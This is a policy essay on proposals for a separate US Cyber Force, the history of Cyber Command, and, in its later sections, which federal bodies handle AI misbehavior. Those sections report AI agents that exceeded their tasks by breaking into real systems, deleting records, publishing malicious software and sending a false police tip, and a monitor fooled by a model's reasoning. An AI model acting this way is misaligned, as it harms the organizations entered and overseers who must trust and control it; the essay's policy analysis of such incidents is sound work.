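Some members of Congress and former officials want a new service, usually called the Cyber Force, to supply Cyber Command's people in place of the existing services. Cyber Command would still direct operations, so Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) insist in *The US military is not organized for cyber war* that creating a service would not be a judgment on Cyber Command's performance.

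The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) sets out the main arguments for a separate service. Each existing service has other priorities and its own standards and promotion rules for cyber staff. When there are too few trained operators, Cyber Command has to raise the problem with several services, none of which is responsible for the whole shortage. A single service could make cyberspace its main mission, offer flexible pay, bring in experts directly as officers, and buy specialized equipment centrally.

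The most detailed plan comes from the Commission on Cyber Force Generation. Two Washington research organizations, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, set up the commission in August 2025. In June 2026 it reported that the Cyber Mission Force was "insufficient" for the threats the country faced. It proposed a service with about 20,000 people on active duty, up to 5,000 in a new Cyber National Guard, and 6,000 civilians to start. Everyone in uniform would be a commissioned officer or a warrant officer, a rank for technical specialists. The new service could belong to the Department of the Army or have a department of its own, which would take longer and cost more.

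This plan would address some of the problems that Lonergan and Snyder found. A service full of warrant officers could let programmers keep programming, and infantry officers would not dominate its promotion boards. It would also have to promote the enlisted operators whom the Army now trains or do without them. Lonergan and Snyder think a separate service may be the only way to resolve the conflict between the two cultures, but they warn that it could also reproduce the same problems. Neither Lonergan nor the commission was neutral. Lonergan had written a report with Montgomery in 2024 that called for a Cyber Force, and the commission's job was to recommend how to organize a new service, not whether to have one.

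The commission estimated that setting up the service would cost $10 billion to $11 billion. *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reported that setup would take at least a year. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of up to 18 months to reach initial capability and $20 billion a year to run the service. By comparison, the Defense Department requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations in fiscal year 2027. Not all of the $20 billion would be new spending, since the existing services already pay many of the people it would employ.

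A Cyber Force might do little for the work that Slayton found neglected. The Army, Navy and Air Force would presumably still run the computers on their own bases and ships, and their administrators would still have to patch them. If the best defenders moved to the new service, the existing services might value the people who stayed even less.

### The case for reforming the present model

Opponents of a new service think it would cause a lot of disruption for an uncertain gain. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former Cyber Command officials think the Cyber Mission Force is already agile and don't want to reorganize it when it needs to be ready. Others point out that cyber operators have to work with soldiers and sailors. An infantry division that needs a network disabled quickly could wait longer for help if the operators belonged to a different service. Some analysts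 also fear that a new service would further separate cyber operations from electronic warfare and psychological operations. These fields had already become more separate when the services set up their own cyber commands.

These critics would rather give Cyber Command more influence over the existing services. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 moved in this direction. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1501 requires the command's leader to set up processes for coordinating the plans and budgets of the Cyber Mission Force. The Defense Department also has a revised plan, called CYBERCOM 2.0, for how the services supply cyber forces.

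Better coordination of budgets would help if the main problem is too little money or too few training places. It would do less about promotion, because Cyber Command can pay for a sergeant's training but has no say over the Army board that later decides whether to promote the sergeant. The Navy's experience suggests that outside pressure can change a service's career rules, though Congress had to intervene, nine years after the Army created its cyber branch.

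### The 2026 vote and the case for waiting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, tried to create the new service through an amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. Novelly (2026) reported in *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* that the amendment would have placed the service under the Army, the first of the commission's two options. Gillibrand argued that growing threats "demand a change to our current approach", according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Gillibrand Pushes for ‘Cyber Force’ Under Army* (2026).

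The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the amendment in June 2026 by 14 votes to 13, with nine Democrats and four Republicans supporting it. The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* reports that the main argument against it was that Congress should wait for the results of a study.

Waiting has some clear advantages. The commission had not weighed a new service against the alternatives, so a study that did would add new information. Congress would also have to settle practical questions that the Congressional Research Service lists, such as whether the new service's chief would join the Joint Chiefs of Staff and whether the law allows enough generals to lead it. The proposal is also tied to the old argument over whether one officer should run both Cyber Command and the NSA.

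But supporters of the present system can always find another reform to wait for. The Cyber Mission Force took from 2012 to 2018 to become ready, and a fair trial of CYBERCOM 2.0 could easily take several years. Waiting for a single study is easier to justify, if Congress acts on it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee was willing to make other changes. The summary of its bill includes a new Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks. The bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The existing services would supply that command's forces, so it would probably threaten them less than a new service that took over their people.

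In the House, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee proposed a different kind of Cyber Force. In the findings of his *United States Cyber Force Act of 2026*, Ogles (2026) describes Cyber Command as properly focused on offense and war, and complains that no uniformed service protects critical infrastructure at home as the Coast Guard protects the country's waters. Such a service would do defensive work that Gillibrand's might not. It would also revive the disagreement between the Pentagon and Homeland Security over who should protect civilian networks.

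In July 2026, Senate Democrats blocked the whole defense bill in protest against the war in Iran, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Senate Dems Block NDAA* (2026). This also held up the new under secretary, although the dispute was unrelated to how the military organizes its cyber forces.

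## What drove the reorganization

In the 1990s, Pentagon insiders who wanted the military to take network operations more seriously described the intrusions of the time as wake-up calls, and the first books on the subject repeated the idea. In their account, an exercise or a break-in alarmed the Defense Department's leaders, who then created the organization they lacked.

Alarm after the 1997 exercise might explain the first task force, which the department set up about 18 months later. The department created Cyber Command nearly 13 years after the exercise and made it a full combatant command nearly 21 years after the exercise, and alarm is unlikely to explain that last decision.

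There are at least five other explanations, and each leads to different expectations about when the department would act, where it would put a new organization and what form the organization would take.

| Explanation | When | Where | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks | Soon after a serious intrusion | Wherever the failure occurred | A fix for the weakness that the intrusion exposed |
| Dependence on insecure networks | Gradually, as networks spread | With the people who run the networks | Central management and better engineering |
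| Officers pressing from inside | When supporters reach senior posts | Near the supporters' own units | A combat unit that can give orders |
| Rivalry among the services | When one service tries to take the lead | Inside each service | Several competing units |
| Civilian leaders and Congress | When foreign threats grow | Wherever civilians choose | Something the services had resisted |
| The NSA extending its reach | When the agency has something others need | Fort Meade | A command under the NSA's director |

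### Shocks and the long gaps between them

The breach of classified networks in October 2008 is the best evidence that shocks drove the reorganization. Network attack and defense had been under separate leaders for four years, and within weeks of the breach Robert Gates put both under the NSA's director. The 1997 exercise also had a clear effect. By November of that year, senior officers were discussing who should take charge of network defense, three months before the Solar Sunrise intrusions made the question urgent.

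Other intrusions changed much less. Moonlight Maze was more serious than Solar Sunrise but had little visible influence on the first task force. Lonergan and Snyder's *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* lists several later cases, including Titan Rain, a Chinese espionage campaign against the Defense Department and other agencies in 2005, and Russian network attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. The department kept attack and defense separate through all of them. No single intrusion obviously explains Cyber Command's elevation in 2018 either.

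Lonergan and Snyder argue that cyberspace has never produced the kind of shock that usually changes a military's culture, such as defeat in war. Their argument is convincing for the Army's cyber branch, whose creation they were explaining, but less so for the first task force. Creating a unit of about 25 people was a much smaller change and needed a much smaller shock.

Shocks are a weaker explanation for what the department built. Eligible Receiver exposed weak passwords and slow reporting, which better training could have improved without a new headquarters. The merger after the 2008 breach also did not directly help the head of Strategic Command count his computers.

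Some of the credit usually given to shocks belongs to the officers and officials who made them visible. Kenneth Minihan proposed the network attack in the 1997 exercise because his warnings had failed to persuade other officers. The Air Force Information Warfare Center noticed Solar Sunrise, and NSA analysts found the hostile program in 2008. Without those units, the intrusions might have alarmed no one. The emergency response teams of the 1990s also counted incidents and used the rising totals to ask for more money.

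### Dependence on insecure networks

The Defense Department created much of the problem itself. In the 1990s, Warner explains, common internet standards let it replace many expensive, specially built military systems with ordinary commercial equipment. But the new connections also ran through networks that the department did not control and that millions of strangers used. In 1996 the Defense Science Board called the result a "tunnel of vulnerability". By 2001 the department had two to three million computers and about 100,000 local networks, according to GAO.

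This growth explains why the problem kept returning and why no service could solve it alone, but not why the solution was a military command. The Navy faced the same dependence and responded with a large change in management that required no new theory of war. In October 2000 it awarded a contract to merge its scattered networks into one, and by 2004 it had cut the number of different applications from 90,000 to 10,000.

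The department as a whole also tried a management solution. In March 1997, about ten weeks before Eligible Receiver, an internal task force warned that US forces were increasingly likely to fail in their missions without better "information assurance", which means keeping information secure, accurate and available to the people who need it. On January 30, 1998, four days before the Air Force noticed Solar Sunrise, the deputy secretary of defense created the Defense-Wide Information Assurance Program. Its job was to plan, coordinate and oversee security work across the department, which later expected to spend at least $6 billion on this work from 2001 through 2005.

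### An office without the power to compel

GAO reviewed the program in 2001 and found that it had never had the staff to do its job. The founding memo called for full operation by August 1998, but the department did not approve an implementation plan until February 1999, and the plan set no new date. The program took eight months to get its first staff. It was supposed to have 30 to 34 people but never had more than 16 at once, and it had 12 during the review, mostly on loan from the NSA and DISA. The Joint Staff and the services were told to send people but often replied that they were short of staff themselves. Some posts were hard to fill because people thought the jobs would hurt their careers.

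The program could not force anyone to answer its requests for information, and it had no budget of its own. It sponsored or joined at least 39 working groups, which reported through separate civilian, military and intelligence chains. Some parts of the department had still not submitted training plans due in August 1998, and the program had done nothing to enforce the deadline. Officials disagreed about whether it should exist. Some told GAO that the department would have had less coordination without it, while others wanted to manage their own security without its involvement.

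The first task force began work in the same year, and John Hamre, the deputy secretary, backed both efforts. It also started with fewer people than planned and borrowed much of its expertise from DISA. But by October 2002 it had more than 100 people, and the services had named units to carry out its orders. The most important difference was probably that the task force had a commander who could, under some conditions, tell the services what to do.

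The task force also had a more attractive job, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that power. Officers could present responding to an intruder as combat, while the assurance program dealt with budgets, training plans and standards. A service may also be more willing to help during an attack than to answer a routine request for data.

The power to give orders did not solve everything either. In March 2001, more than two years after the task force began work, a companion GAO report listed individual units' compliance with vulnerability alerts among the department's remaining problems. According to GAO, the department created a leadership group of senior executives for information assurance in February 2002, but in 2003 the department still had no comprehensive way to measure whether its organizations were following security policy.

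### Civilian leaders and Posen's theory

The assurance program failed to get its staff even though it had a senior civilian sponsor, which is evidence that pressure from civilians is not enough. The best-known argument for the importance of civilians comes from the political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen drew on organization theory, which suggests that armed forces tend to keep doing what they already know because they dislike uncertainty and protect their budgets and independence. He also drew on balance of power theory, which suggests that a growing foreign threat makes political leaders pay closer attention to their forces and push them to change. Civilians usually lack the technical knowledge to design the change, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are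 willing to work with them.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes in the same tradition, gives further reasons to expect resistance. In peacetime nobody can prove that a new method works. Officers also have only one possible employer, which makes them especially loyal to their organization. According to the notes, innovations that cross service boundaries will face "extremely hard going". Network defense crossed every service boundary, and the first task force began in a period without a major war, so by this theory it should have needed a strong push from outside.

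Hamre demanded to know who was in charge and protected the plan for a task force from its opponents. Donald Rumsfeld split attack from defense in 2004, and Gates merged them again. Minihan was a good example of a maverick, although he was also a general who ran a large agency.

The theory's account of foreign threats fits the early steps badly. The United States had no rival of similar strength in 1998, and the Solar Sunrise intruders turned out to be teenagers. American leaders were reacting mainly to their country's own weakness. The theory fits better in 2018, when Russian and Chinese hacking was a much larger concern and Congress had ordered the elevation of Cyber Command.

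Civilians also played a smaller role in 1998 than the theory suggests. Officers wrote the options, and the Joint Chiefs overruled their own deputies to choose one. Civilians later disagreed among themselves. Officials under two presidents tried to give Cyber Command and the NSA separate leaders, and Congress made that harder. Civilian intervention can therefore explain why someone had the power to settle an argument, but not always which side won.

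### Inside advocates and Rosen's theory

The political scientist Stephen Rosen gives civilians a smaller role. According to a review quoted by the publisher of his book *Winning the Next War*, he found that civilian leaders have little influence on military innovation and that tight budgets do not make it harder. The point about budgets fits the events of 1998 fairly well. In June, Air Force leaders decided on the cost-cutting that led to the end of the 609th squadron, but in July the Joint Chiefs still ordered the creation of the task force.

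Rosen set two conditions for major change (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Senior officers must redefine how their service will fight, and they must create a path to promotion for younger officers who adopt the new approach. The second condition matters because, without that path, those younger officers end up in a specialty that "does not qualify [them] for flag rank", meaning the rank of general or admiral (*Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War*, U.S. Naval Institute, 2014). One of Rosen's main examples is aircraft carriers and the work of Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics.

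The new ideas came early. In 1995, Air Force leaders endorsed a paper calling information a realm of operations. In the late 1990s, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, a former fighter pilot, argued that computer networks should change how the Navy fought, and complained that the services often denied "operator" status to people with the necessary skills.

The promotion paths came too late to cause the reorganization. The Army abolished its first career field for information specialists in 2006, and the services didn't create lasting cyber careers until 2010 or later. The early leaders had made their careers in other fields. A fighter pilot led the first task force, Cyber Command's first three leaders had experience in intelligence, and Vice Admiral Barry McCullough, the first head of Fleet Cyber Command, was a surface warfare officer.

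Rosen's theory may still explain whether the change lasts. It concerns the military services, which, unlike Cyber Command, control promotion. William Hartman's rise from an Army cyber brigade to acting head of Cyber Command is an early sign that cyber officers can advance. But officers who joined the Army's cyber branch as lieutenants in 2014 will probably not be candidates for the top jobs until the late 2030s.

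Inside advocates mattered even without a new career path. Minihan, Walter Rhoads and John Campbell helped make the case or write the plans in the 1990s, and Warner writes that Keith Alexander advocated creating Cyber Command before he led it. Their main advantage was having a plan ready when senior leaders wanted one. But they did not get everything they asked for. The Air Force wanted the first task force in San Antonio, near its own experts, but it went to DISA.

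### Rivalry and White's study of the services

Rivalry alone would have produced several separate organizations, as it did between 1993 and 1995, when the services created five main units for information warfare. Sarah White's Harvard dissertation, *Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation* (2019), examines why these units differed so much and compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force developed their cyber doctrine.

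White argues that communities within a service, such as codebreakers or communications officers, understand a new technology through their past operations. This experience can keep them from seriously considering other choices. The effect is stronger when senior leaders give little guidance, because each community is then freer to act on its own. The communities bargain with each other, and over time the service settles on an approach that suits its main mission and dominant culture.

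The early record supports this. After the vague directive of 1992, the Navy gave the work to its codebreakers, while the Air Force created a squadron and supported it with ideas from airpower. White found that the services' doctrines grew more alike once network operations became a major joint activity. Their career systems took longer to converge, perhaps because Cyber Command could set training standards but not decide promotions.

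The same idea may explain why network operations did better than the broader field of information operations. White's *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine* (2023) follows the Army's largely unsuccessful attempts over four decades to create a lasting doctrine for information. It argues that the communities within a military help determine whether a new doctrine survives. Signals intelligence units supported network operations. The Army's specialists in information operations had a short training course and a reputation for mediocrity, so they were poorly placed to defend their field.

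Rivalry also helps explain why the new organizations were joint. Each service could accept a joint command because none of the others owned it.

Services can often avoid such arguments by dividing the work. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of General William DePuy, who was changing the Army's doctrine in the 1970s and decided not to try to change the Air Force as well. He more or less agreed to leave everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield to the Air Force. An agreement like that works poorly for connected networks, because an intruder can move from one side of the line to the other.

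### The NSA's reach

The NSA's ambition best explains why Cyber Command ended up beside the agency at Fort Meade. The NSA gained authority to develop attack techniques in 1997, its director took over the joint attack organization in 2004 and the defensive one in 2008, and Cyber Command's headquarters opened in 2010. Each step brought more military network operations to Fort Meade.

The NSA could not take charge of network defense whenever it wanted, since the military services had refused to let it do so in 1998. Its influence grew after the Defense Department needed more people who could break into foreign networks. Warner quotes a Clinton administration strategy that described the NSA as the only organization able to connect data on intrusions with foreign signals intelligence. The department may have chosen Fort Meade because the NSA was ambitious or because it was the most capable organization,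 and the public evidence does not clearly show which.

It is also unclear how much the NSA gained as an institution. Its director got a fourth star and command of thousands of people, but the agency mostly lent resources to Cyber Command. Leading both organizations may have increased the director's influence more than the NSA's.

### A new mission or larger old ones

The military was already doing most of the work that Cyber Command took over in 2010. Response teams had been defending military networks since around 1990, intelligence units had been breaking into foreign systems, and the 609th had combined attack and defense for one region. Gates was broadly right that his order did not expand the military's powers.

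The main change in 1998 was in who had authority over existing network defense work. For the first time, an officer below the top civilian leaders could direct the defense of every service's networks, at least after an alert reached a certain level.

A new mission developed only after the department created Cyber Command, so that mission cannot explain the command's creation. Cyber Command was supposed to defend the country against major attacks from the start, but it began building dedicated teams for that purpose only after late 2012. From 2018 it also operated continuously against foreign hackers in peacetime, which went well beyond anything the first task force had permission to do. Until 2010 the department had mostly enlarged and combined existing missions, and the larger organization then made a new one possible.

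### Why no single cause is enough

For almost every explanation, there is a case where its cause was present, the other causes were weak or missing, and the results were poor. Moonlight Maze was a serious shock but changed the organization little. Dependence and a civilian sponsor led to an assurance office that could not keep half its posts filled for long. Inside advocates got the 609th squadron, which lasted about three years. Rivalry led to service units that could not direct one another, and the NSA did not get control of network defense in 1998 despite its expertise.

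Shocks explain the reorganization only in combination with the inside advocates and civilian leaders. In both 1998 and 2008, a senior civilian who could impose a decision learned of an alarming event when officers already had organizations or plans to offer. Without a plan, the result might have been another coordination office, and the services could have kept arguing about who should lead if no senior civilian had stepped in.

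Dependence explains why the problem persisted between those moments. Rivalry and the NSA's expertise explain the command's form and location more than its timing. If analysts had not found the hostile program in 2008, the merger would probably have happened later anyway, because senior officers were already considering it. If the NSA had been weaker, the department might still have created a joint command, but it would have had less reason to put it at Fort Meade.

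The 2018 elevation had a different mix of causes. By then Cyber Command had its own teams and Congress had ordered the change, so supporters no longer needed a new emergency to make their case.

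## Who in the US government is responsible for AI misbehavior

The US military has had a commander in charge of defending its networks since 1998. As of December 2026, no federal official has a similar job for AI misbehavior, and the government's most direct response to it is a voluntary agreement with six companies. On December 3 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would introduce controls so that their models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into several organizations' computers.

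### How misbehavior differs from misuse and software failure

Nobody intends AI misbehavior. Most known cases involve agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task and choose many of the steps themselves. For example, an agent asked to collect figures on medical spending might break into the server that holds them.

In misuse, a person intends the harm. For example, a fraudster could tell the same agent to break into the same server and steal patients' details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use the company's Claude models for hacking, surveillance, scams and other purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. Police can handle such cases much like other crimes, by looking for the person responsible.

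Ordinary software failures are also unintended, but the program is following instructions that programmers wrote. If a payroll program pays everyone twice, somebody can find the faulty line and correct it. Nobody wrote a line telling the agent to break into the medical server, so its developer has to work out why it did so and change its training, and may never find a definite cause.

Real incidents can fit more than one of these descriptions. Anthropic reclassified some of its own within six weeks.

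### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" (The National, 2026), and Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs.

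Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in the search. In each one, testers told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and said the model had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet, and the model entered a real organization's systems.

Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped after concluding that its target was real. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as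 serious.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model. On September 9 it withdrew that judgment and called the behavior misaligned, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

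The second judgment rests on better evidence, but the first was partly right, because Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four break-ins. The same incident can be both a failure of the test setup and misbehavior by the model. That could matter for any future reporting rule, since a developer allowed to choose the label could also decide whether to report.

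In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that behavior in a simulation may not predict behavior elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a related case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain what it did.

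### Incidents on government systems

In June, an OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI sent that message to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents released in parliament. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the message arrived. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and may introduce an AI safety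 law in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects accounts of the breach, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

American government websites had similar problems on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

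In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

The developers found most of these incidents long after they happened:

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer notified those affected |
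|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's first three known break-ins | From April 2026 | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | August | By September 9 |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 |

(The Medicare date is in Australian time. In the United States it was still June 18.)

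Anthropic began notifying organizations three days after finding its first break-ins, while OpenAI took at least four weeks to contact Australia after learning of one. A reporting deadline could shorten this delay, but it would do less about the months before anyone noticed, which depended on how closely the developers watched their own systems. On October 16 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

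Improving monitoring will not be simple either. One kind of monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

### The division of authority in December 2026

Six federal bodies have work that touches on these incidents. None can require a developer to report them as a matter of course.

| Body | Legal basis | Main task | Power over an AI developer | Who must report incidents to it |
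|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Tests models and develops guidance | None | Nobody, except by agreement |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Act of Congress, 2018 | Helps protect civilian networks | Very limited | Federal agencies, and some companies when intruders enter their systems |
| FBI | Criminal and investigative laws | Investigates crimes | Can seek evidence through warrants and subpoenas | Nobody in general |
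| NSA | Presidential orders and defense law | Foreign intelligence, security of national security systems | None over how a developer runs its models | Operators of national security systems |
| Cyber Command | Title 10 | Military network operations | None | Military units |
| White House task force | Presidential decision and a charter | Studies AI policy, follows up the companies' commitments | None of its own | Nobody |

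California requires more of developers than the federal government does. Under a state law that took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have hurt anyone.

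### The NSA and Cyber Command

The NSA and Cyber Command are the most visible users of AI on this list. In early September 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both, told the NSA's staff that he was replacing its directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the changes would begin in October. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that a former official expected all five centers to be fully operational by January.

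The NSA's reorganization is meant to get intelligence to forces in the field faster, which has little to do with AI misbehavior. Some important details were still unsettled in September, including how it would affect the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command. The agency's leaders knew that moving so quickly would "break things", and officials still resent a reorganization about a decade ago that tried to merge the agency's offensive and defensive work.

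The NSA also set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect AI systems from attackers. That work is closer to the problem of AI misbehavior, because people who can keep a model from being hijacked will understand a good deal about how models go wrong. But the NSA can issue security orders only for national security systems, such as classified networks, not for the computers on which a private company tests its models.

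Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025. Matishak reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026) that the command had asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. In its budget documents, the command says operators need AI to search large amounts of data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than people can alone.

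Ronzelle Green, a Coast Guard Reserve admiral who had run research at a military mapping agency, took over the post in September. Several sources told Matishak that Green should start by organizing the command's scattered AI projects. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one official said. Cyber Command therefore had no clear center for its own use of AI or for other people's use of it.

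Cyber Command's existing authority would still cover one kind of misbehavior. If an AI agent got into an Army server, the command's defenders could remove it as they would a human intruder, because military doctrine defines a defensive operation by the threat and not by anyone's intentions. They could not order the company running the agent to shut it down. Disabling the agent on commercial servers in the United States would also raise legal problems that an operation against a foreign server would not.

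### The FBI and CISA

As part of their ordinary work on hacking, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, deal with attackers who use AI. The FBI usually leads the effort to find the attacker, while CISA leads the effort to help the victim.

The FBI has the strongest powers of the six, because prosecutors can help it obtain warrants and subpoenas. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" enter a computer without authorization. In the Opus 4.7 case, Anthropic's testers wanted an attack on a fictional company, and the model attacked a real one. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that anyone at Anthropic intended the real attack. The case would be different if an employee had watched that attack and let it continue, so the FBI could have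 good reason to investigate even if no charges follow. Australia planned to investigate whether the Medicare breach broke the law there, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny.

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws, but it mostly offers advice to private companies. Suppose an AI agent enters one federal department's website through a flaw in widely used software. CISA can order every civilian department to install the patch, which might stop the next agent too, but it cannot order the developer to change the agent.

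The reporting rules have a similar gap. Federal agencies must tell CISA about security incidents, and a 2022 law provides for critical infrastructure companies, such as power companies and banks, to report serious ones under rules that CISA writes. These duties fall on the organization whose systems an intruder has entered. In July the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed Claude's break-ins, so they could not have reported them. Anthropic had records of the break-ins, but these duties did not apply to it because it was not the victim.

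### The testing center at Commerce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is probably the government body whose work comes closest to AI misbehavior. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and is not a regulator. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.

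CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its staff test their models before and after release, but developers can legally refuse. Lutnick's instructions also stressed risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which mainly concern what a person could do with a model. Testing whether a model can break into a bank shows how useful it would be to a criminal. To find out whether it would do so unasked, testers have to give it a different task and watch what it does.

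Pre-release tests may also miss the behavior. Anthropic admitted that its own tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. CAISI's staff could probably help a developer study an incident afterward, but the center has no authority to take charge of one.

### The task force and the September commitments

President Trump announced the White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI, on October 4, 2026. In *Trump unveils AI task force*, Ruberry (2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. By December the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was its chair, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC was one of three vice chairs.

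The task force must report on AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that limiting new rules was part of the task force's purpose from the start. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027.

The task force also follows up the accord that the six companies signed in September. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House published these:

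- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

This was an improvement on an accord with no deadlines, and the planned controls address AI misbehavior directly. Outsiders will be able to check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor has done any good. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to tell the government about an incident.

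An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor may see. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what a serious arrangement involves. METR is investigating the four Claude break-ins, and it can read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. A company with a much narrower contract could still truthfully say that it had an outside auditor.

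The accord also covers only its signers. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, nor have the many businesses that run agents built on someone else's model. If a shipping company downloads a free model, uses it as an agent and finds that the agent has entered a customer's network, the accord does not require the company to do anything.

The FTC's role may make the voluntary commitments slightly more enforceable. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke public promises about privacy. It might be able to do the same to a company that advertised safety controls it did not have. It can also order companies to answer questions about their business. But only the commission, not the task force, can decide to use these powers.

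At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside advisory group. Gold (2026) reported in *Exclusive: White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the council would study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last area could include which agency should be in charge when a model acts against its operators' wishes, but the council can only advise.

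## Whether AI misbehavior could follow the same path

An organization responsible for AI misbehavior would need roughly what network defense needed in the 1990s: a demonstration of the problem that leaders could not dismiss, a named person in charge, an existing organization with the expertise to host it, a recognized category of work that justified budgets and careers, the power to give orders, and trained people. The Defense Department did not acquire these in a fixed order. Its first task force had a commander and a host in 1998, ten years before the department settled on a definition of cyberspace.

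| Step | Network defense | AI misbehavior in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Eligible Receiver 97, then Solar Sunrise | Break-ins during tests, false forms on government websites | Exists |
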